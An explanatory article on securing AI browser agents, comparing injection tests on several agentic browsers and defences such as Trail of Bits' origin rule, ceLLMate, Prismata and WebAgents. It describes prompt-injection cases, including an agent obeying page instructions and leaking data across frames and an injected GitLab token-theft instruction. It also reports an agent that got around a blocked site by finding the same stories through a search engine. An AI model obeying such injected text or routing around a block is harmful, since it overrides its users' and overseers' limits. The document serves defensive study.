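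Chrome's agent read frames from other origins, which is consistent with Parker's account that the first version restricted where the agent could act but not what it could read. The researchers had asked the agent for information about those pages, so a gating function could have judged the frames relevant. The result therefore doesn't show that a separate reading list failed.

For the basic injection test, the researchers asked each agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Chrome, Claude and Comet refused. The researchers then demonstrated data theft with Atlas, both from a frame to the surrounding page and from the page to a frame. Chrome, Claude and Comet had enough access for a similar attack if an injection succeeded, but the researchers didn't find one that worked on them.

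The same four agents could also have submitted a form on another site on an attacker's behalf. The danger is greater with Claude for Chrome, a browser extension with access to all sites, because it could also run its own code inside a page or frame from another origin. With such an agent, little besides the model's own judgement would protect the shop's payment frame.

Another risk doesn't require injection. Atlas, Chrome and Comet could carry information from earlier chats into later ones, sometimes without recording its source. If an agent once read a page with the wrong address for the shop's test site, it might use that address weeks later, when the page was no longer open and the mistake was hard to trace.

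Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete injection attack. That objection is partly fair, since an instruction to obey the page helps the attacker a lot. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner wanted to learn what other protection remains when an injection works, and in Atlas very little did. Anthropic and Perplexity hadn't replied when the researchers published. The researchers' project page, updated on April 15, lists Firefox both as having declined the report and as not having replied.

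The paper advises people to avoid agentic browsers for now. The project page recommends only caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome. Both recommendations are based on tests from early 2026, and several of these products have probably changed since.

### A stricter rule from Trail of Bits

The security company Trail of Bits reached a similar conclusion after testing several agentic browsers. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that researchers got agents to repeat false information and to leak data from sites where the user was logged in. In another test, an agent opened a link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. This is a problem for any read-only permission, because opening a page sends a request, and a badly designed site may change something in response. Chrome's restriction on addresses written by the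 model could block some of these links, but the origin alone wouldn't identify them.

The affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a company agree on when to publish a flaw. Trail of Bits therefore didn't name the products, so readers can't check whether the vendors have fixed the flaws.

Its proposed remedy also extends the same-origin policy, but with a simpler rule than Chrome's. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests to any origin. If it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If it contains two or more, the agent may not send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

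Under Trail of Bits' rule, once the agent in the checkout test had read a page at staging.shop.example, it could send requests only there. It couldn't open the sign-in page at login.example.org, so the test would stop before payment. The rule doesn't depend on a model's judgement of relevance, so it's much harder to manipulate than Chrome's, but it rules out most tasks that involve more than one site. Chrome's rule allows those tasks, with some risk that the model misjudges which sites are relevant.

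Trail of Bits recommends a less drastic measure, which is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. The user can log in again there if a task needs it.

### Site permissions and the people who grant them

Other products give users or administrators different controls. Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that Claude for Chrome blocks some sensitive sites entirely, including banks, and shows a warning when the user lets it take most actions on the internet. Atlas has a setting that lets its agent use the user's logins, and it stays on until the user changes it. This is convenient, but a developer who turned it on for one task could forget to turn it off before the next.

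Morales's *Comet Policies and Controls* describes policies that companies using Perplexity's browser can set to allow or block websites by address pattern. These policies apply to all browsing, so blocking www.shop.example would presumably block employees as well as the agent, which wouldn't suit a shop whose staff need the live site. Google's `GeminiActOnWeb` policies appear to avoid this by applying only to the agent.

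Controls that ask the user each time depend on the user reading the question, and there is good reason to doubt that users will. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite studies from 2007 to 2010 in which people didn't reliably notice or act on security warnings, and in which frequent requests for permission led to less secure behaviour. Those studies are old and looked at people using web browsers and Windows, not AI agents. Agents could well make the problem worse, since people use them to avoid watching every step. A participant in the W3C discussion called confirmation fatigue the biggest problem with keeping a person in the loop. Another pointed out that if the website asks the question, the agent can click "yes" itself.

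To reduce the number of questions, researchers in a project listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab studied what influences people's decisions about agents' access to data, then trained a model to predict those decisions. This could work well for routine requests. It seems riskier for the shop's two sites, because the model might predict that a developer who has approved twenty forms on staging would very likely approve an almost identical one on the live site.

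Another W3C participant suggested asking for approval once at the start of a task, or of each part of it, and keeping the agent logged out everywhere else. The developer would approve staging.shop.example, login.example.org and pay.example.net together, while still thinking about the scope, instead of answering a question at every step. The agent would then have no administrator rights if it reached www.shop.example. But if the live shop accepts guest orders, the developer would still need to block the agent from acting there.

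## ceLLMate: rules on the requests an agent sends

If Chrome lets an agent press "Place order" at staging.shop.example, it also lets the agent save changes on that site's administration pages. ceLLMate, a research system developed mainly at the University of California San Diego, can allow the order and block the changes. It checks the requests that the agent's browser sends and blocks actions that the user's task doesn't need.

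### Why a click is hard to police

A browser agent works by clicking, typing and scrolling. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody could write a sensible rule allowing a click at position (246, 1023) and forbidding clicks elsewhere, because what is at that position depends on the site, what has already happened on the page and the size of the screen. People want rules about orders and deletions, but the program enforcing the rules receives only coordinates, a mismatch the paper calls the semantic gap.

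Restricting one of the agent's tools doesn't prevent it from looking for the same content another way. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers stopped Browser Use's navigation tool from opening Hacker News. The agent noted that a security policy had blocked the site, then looked for the same stories through the search engine DuckDuckGo.

The browser usually has to send an HTTP request before an agent's action on a page can change anything on the server. The request has an address, a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit data, and sometimes a body containing the submitted data. These parts have a fairly stable meaning. For example, a POST request to `https://gitlab.com/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds a login key to an account on GitLab, a site where programmers store code, regardless of which button the agent pressed.

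### From sitemap to blocked request

ceLLMate has three stages. In the first, registration, a site's developers publish an agent sitemap and a set of policies at a well-known address on their site. The sitemap gives each security-relevant request a name and a description. A policy then uses those names to allow an action, deny it or allow it on a condition. In the researchers' example for Amazon, one policy allows the action `PlaceOrder` if the total is no more than a given amount.

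The second stage, policy selection, starts when the user describes a task. A language model predicts which sites the task needs, and ceLLMate rejects the task if the description leaves this unclear. For each site, the model then picks the smallest set of policies that is enough for the task and fills in any values, such as a $50 limit. The user can change the selection before confirming it. The model receives only the task and the published policies, so a malicious review or comment can't influence its choice.

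In the third stage, enforcement, a Chrome extension intercepts every request from the agent's session and looks it up in a table. If the request matches an action in the sitemap that none of the selected policies allows, the extension blocks it. It also blocks requests to other sites, except those the developers have listed as necessary, such as a server that supplies images. But if a request goes to a permitted site and matches nothing in the sitemap, the extension lets it through.

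### A sitemap and policy for the shop

Suppose the fictional shop's developer also wants the agent to compare the kettle's prices on staging and the live site. The earlier scope statement forbade opening www.shop.example, so the developer changes that line to let the agent read the live product page but submit nothing there. This sitemap names the relevant requests, with an asterisk matching any further text.

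| Action | Method | Address |
|---|---|---|
| `AddToStagingCart` | POST | `https://staging.shop.example/cart/add*` |
| `PlaceStagingOrder` | POST | `https://staging.shop.example/checkout/place-order*` |
| `ChangeStagingSettings` | POST | `https://staging.shop.example/admin/*` |
| `ViewLiveProduct` | GET | `https://www.shop.example/kettle*` |
| `SubmitToLiveSite` | POST | `https://www.shop.example/*` |

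Each site needs its own action names because a single `PlaceOrder` action covering both would let the agent buy a real kettle. If the live site also accepts changes through other methods, such as PUT or DELETE, each method needs its own entry.

The developer writes three policies. `fill_staging_cart` allows the first action, and `read_live_product` allows the fourth. `place_test_order` allows `PlaceStagingOrder` if the payment key on the checkout page has the right prefix. No policy allows the agent to change settings or submit anything to the live site. Once the developer confirms the selection, the session has this combined policy:

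```json
{
  "domain": "shop.example",
  "selected_policies": {
    "fill_staging_cart": {},
    "place_test_order": { "keyPrefix": "pk_test_" },
    "read_live_product": {}
  },
  "allowed_domains": ["login.example.org", "pay.example.net"]
}
```

The condition on the payment key improves on the scope statement, which relied on the agent to find and interpret the key. With ceLLMate, the sitemap can specify which element of the checkout page holds the key, and a short function can check the prefix. The last line of the policy is much less precise. The shop's sitemap has no rules for the login company or the payment provider, so the agent could send them any request unless those companies published their own sitemaps and the task included them.

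When the agent presses "Place order" on staging, the browser prepares a POST request to `https://staging.shop.example/checkout/place-order`. The extension intercepts the request and matches it to `PlaceStagingOrder`, which has a condition. To check the condition, the extension uses the key it read from the checkout page and stored earlier, because that page may be gone by the time the request is ready. The key begins with `pk_test_`, so the extension lets the order through.

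Later, the agent follows the absolute link to the live kettle page, which opens because the GET request matches `ViewLiveProduct`. If the agent then presses "Add to basket", the browser prepares a POST request to `https://www.shop.example/cart/add`. This matches `SubmitToLiveSite`, which no selected policy allows, so the extension blocks the request before it leaves the browser. This happens even if the button has the same label and position as the one on staging and the agent believes it's still on staging.

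### What the evaluation measured

Most of the evaluation tests whether a language model can choose the right policies. Meng and colleagues rewrote tasks from WebBench, an existing collection, to name the site naturally and include realistic limits, such as a maximum price. The resulting set has 149 retail tasks on sites such as Amazon and eBay, 36 travel tasks on sites such as Airbnb, and 24 tasks on code-hosting sites such as GitLab. Two researchers independently worked out the smallest set of policies for each task, then resolved their disagreements.

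The table shows how often each model chose exactly the right set. The second figure in each cell is the result after the researchers gave the model notes about that type of site, such as how a wishlist differs from a shopping cart.

| Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 96.6%, then 99.3% | 97.3%, then 98.7% | 99.3%, then 100% |
| Travel | 94.4%, then 97.2% | 97.2%, then 97.2% | 100%, then 100% |
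| Code hosting | 95.8%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 95.8%, then 95.8% |

The first figures are probably a better guide to how a model would do on an unfamiliar site, because the researchers wrote the notes after studying the models' mistakes and appear to have measured the improvement on the same tasks. The code-hosting results are also imprecise, since a single mistake among 24 tasks lowers the score by about four percentage points.

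Filling in values was harder without the notes, and the models got between 81 and 97 percent of the 32 retail tasks that needed values fully right. A common mistake was leaving out a quantity that the task only implied. With the notes, the models got all 32 tasks right.

In a separate test, the models predicted which sites a task needed with 93 to 100 percent accuracy, depending on the model and the number of sites. They sometimes added a site the task hadn't mentioned, such as sony.com when the task named a Sony product, and sometimes left out a site the task had mentioned.

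The paper takes an example attack from WASP, a benchmark for prompt injection. A user asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue, but the issue contains an instruction to create an access token with full rights and send it to the attacker. If the selected policy allows only commenting, the extension blocks the request to create a token even when the agent tries to follow the injected instruction. The researchers argue that this makes it possible to calculate the maximum success rate of a set of attacks from the policies alone.

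That argument works for actions the policy forbids, but an agent that is allowed to comment can still be misled into posting private information in a comment. By design, ceLLMate doesn't track where information comes from or where it goes. The calculation also assumes that the sitemap lists every request an attacker could use.

ceLLMate added a modest delay of 7 to 15 percent in a test on GitLab. A script that made 11 page visits took an average of 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.94 seconds with 100 entries in the lookup table, and 16.02 seconds with 300. GitLab documents about 190 operations, so a realistic table would fall between those two sizes.

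### Missing and outdated sitemaps

Meng and colleagues argue that a site's own developers should write its sitemap, because they know which requests matter and want to protect their users. The researchers compare the work to documenting an API and suggest that popular web frameworks could generate sitemaps automatically, though they leave this for future work.

The comparison with documentation is reasonable, but documentation often falls behind the code. The argument about motives also doesn't apply to every site. Amazon is the paper's main example of a shop that might publish policies for agents, yet it went to court to keep Perplexity's agent out of its store. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) objects to relying on exhaustive site maps that developers must build by hand for each site.

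For the shop's two sites, this objection is fairly weak, since one team owns both and knows what their forms do. Keeping the sitemap up to date is the bigger problem, particularly on staging, where new code arrives first. If a developer renames `/checkout/place-order` to `/checkout/submit` and forgets to update the sitemap, the request no longer matches an entry, so the extension lets it through without checking the payment key. The live site is better protected because its entry covers every POST address.

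The paper's answer to this problem is that ceLLMate falls back to the status quo when a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, and that developers can correct the sitemap once they notice. The site is no less safe than without ceLLMate, but the user may not know that ceLLMate has fallen back. A developer who has confirmed a policy with a condition on the payment key would reasonably expect the condition to apply.

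The same presumably applies to a site with no sitemap if the task names it, so the agent could open the site and do anything there, as it can today. If the task doesn't name the site, the extension blocks it, so the agent in the checkout test couldn't reach www.supplier.example even though the supplier has published no sitemap.

It would be safer to reverse the default and block every state-changing request that the sitemap doesn't list. AISI's experiment with GPT-6 Astra found a large benefit from applying the same default to a written scope. On ordinary websites, blocking unlisted requests would break many pages, because they send POST requests for analytics and other background work. On its own staging site, the shop could find the necessary requests by going through the checkout once by hand.

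Even a complete sitemap can miss a change the site makes when the agent opens a page. If opening `/buy?item=kettle` on the live shop put a kettle in the basket, the extension would let the request through, because the sitemap blocks only POST requests there.

### Choosing the wrong policy

If the model selects too few policies, the agent gets stuck, and the user can add the missing ones. Selecting too many is more dangerous because the task still succeeds and nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

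ceLLMate's main safeguard is the user's confirmation, and the policies' names affect how easily the user spots a mistake. If the shop offered both `place_test_order` and `place_live_order`, a developer in a hurry could miss the difference. It would be better to offer no policy for live orders in test sessions. The model then couldn't grant that permission by mistake, because it chooses from existing policies and doesn't write its own.

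The benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would confuse staging with production, because its tasks name the site and describe what the user wants, as ceLLMate requires. The shop developer's original instruction to test the checkout named staging but didn't say which actions were acceptable, and many real instructions are even less specific.

A correctly chosen policy can also be too coarse. The scope statement allows at most five orders, but ceLLMate judges each request without counting earlier ones. Meng and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to check out a basket worth less than 50 dollars and does so twice, at 49 dollars each. They plan to store past actions so that a policy can limit the total.

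Values taken from the page can be out of date, too. If the agent raises the quantity from one kettle to 40 and orders before the page shows the new total, a price limit could be checked against the old total and allow the order. The proposed remedy is a "browser lockout", which would delay the agent's next action until the effects of the previous one have finished. It requires more information from the site's developers and another layer of software between the agent and the browser.

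### When every operation has the same address

Railway uses one address for every operation, including the call that deleted PocketOS's volume. Rules for such a service have to distinguish operations by the request's body. ceLLMate's sitemap entries have a field for matching the body, but it is empty in the Amazon entries shown in the paper.

Suppose the shop moved all its operations to `https://staging.shop.example/graphql`. The sitemap could identify `AddToStagingCart` by an `addToCart` operation in the request body and `PlaceStagingOrder` by a `placeOrder` operation. But a GraphQL request can contain several operations, and the sender can give the request any label, so a rule that checked only for `addToCart` might admit a request that also contained `deleteProduct`. The extension would have to parse the body, check every operation and refuse anything it couldn't interpret.

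The operation in a request may still not be enough to show whether the request is within scope. Railway's deletion call doesn't name the environment, so a rule that allowed deletions only on staging would need its own list of staging volumes. ceLLMate would have missed the PocketOS request anyway, as a browser allowlist would, because it assumes that the agent can act only through web pages and can't read local files.

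WebSockets cause a similar problem inside the browser. Google Docs and the design tool Figma can send a user's edits over WebSockets, often in private formats, and one message may combine several edits. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate can't yet apply its rules to this traffic and leave this for future work.

### Prismata: limits from the structure of the page

Villa, Tan and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released Prismata in July 2026. It needs nothing from a site's developers. Prismata works out which parts of a page came from the site and which came from third parties, then limits what the agent can see and click.

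A web page is a tree of nested elements. The "Place order" button might sit inside a form, inside the main part of the page. For each button, link and field, Prismata gives a language model the user's task and the chain of elements leading to that control. It hides the rest of the page from the model, so a malicious review elsewhere on the page can't make the model treat the settings button as part of the task.

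The chain itself sometimes includes text written by a stranger, so Prismata reads the chain one level at a time from the top. If it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it marks everything below as untrusted before reading any of it. Depending on the task, it then removes that content or makes it read-only. Ordinary code enforces this by rejecting any click on a control the agent isn't allowed to use.

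This would help with the fake review on staging that told the agent to change the shop's settings, which Chrome's origin sets couldn't stop. A checkout test doesn't require reviews, so Prismata would probably remove the review. It should also disable the settings button.

The method depends on text from strangers rarely appearing above a control the agent can press. Villa and Tan examined 90,408 pieces of this untrusted content on 5,664 saved pages and found that only 1.2 percent had a control below them. Only 94 of those had no earlier clue, such as a heading, that the content was untrusted. They consider 79 of the 94 low-risk because the controls were ordinary links, which again assumes that opening a link changes nothing. Language models labelled the pages, so these counts contain some error.

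In tests on WebArena's imitation sites, three kinds of malicious pop-up succeeded in 85.5 percent of attempts on average without Prismata and 0.7 percent with it. When there was no attack, the agent completed 29.9 percent of its tasks without Prismata and 26.6 percent with it. The results on WASP are less informative because the basic attack succeeded only once in 21 attempts even without Prismata.

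Prismata's protection also takes more money and time to run than ceLLMate's table of rules. On a set of 20 tasks, it raised the language model cost from about $1.11 to $1.62, even with stored results reused where possible. The time spent on model requests adds up to about 4,130 seconds with Prismata and 1,650 without it, although some of those requests can run at the same time.

These results are good evidence that Prismata stops the agent from pressing things that attackers have put on a page, but they don't show that it would keep the agent on staging. Prismata judges each button by the task and the elements around it, and the live checkout has almost the same structure as the staging one, so "Place order" on www.shop.example would still look like part of a checkout test. Prismata also checks only actions on page elements, so it wouldn't stop the agent from opening the live address directly.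 ceLLMate can distinguish staging from the live site because every request includes the host.

### WebAgents: a signed package in place of clicks

A site could also offer agents named tools, such as one for placing an order, so they wouldn't need to click. Meng and colleagues doubted that many sites would do this soon, noting that most of the web took about two decades to adopt encryption. Their own proposal faces a milder version of the same problem, since they also ask sites to publish something new.

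Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs signed task packages and described it in *WebAgents* in November. A publisher writes a package containing the steps of a task and the tools it needs, then signs it so that users can detect changes. The package can request access but can't grant it to itself. The user's own software, called the runtime, checks the package and asks which permissions to grant. It then locks the approved model, tools and limits into a plan and checks them again just before the work starts.

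In one demonstration, a fictional airline published a package with tools for finding flights and making simulated purchases. The fictional shop could publish a similar package with a tool for test orders. The runtime would connect that tool to staging.shop.example, and the package couldn't switch it to www.shop.example because it isn't allowed to choose arbitrary addresses.

In the researchers' tests, the runtime blocked all 716 deliberate violations, such as altered packages, missing consent and calls to tools the user hadn't approved. It also accepted all 295 harmless requests designed to follow the same paths. Switching off individual checks let violations through. Without the checks on outputs, for example, the runtime blocked only 17.9 percent of the violations involving faulty outputs.

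The perfect score on 716 cases is convincing evidence that the runtime's code enforces the rules its designers intended. But the designers wrote the 61 templates that the cases came from, and during development they fixed a fault that the tests had revealed. The suite ran offline with simulated models and services, and it didn't include the airline package. The results therefore don't measure how often a real agent would go out of scope on a live website, and they aren't comparable with Prismata's attack results.

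Fenoglio and colleagues also acknowledge that a malicious instruction can still misuse a tool the user has approved. If the developer connected the test-order tool to the live shop by mistake, the runtime would enforce a plan that placed real orders. Stopping the run wouldn't cancel orders the shop had already received.
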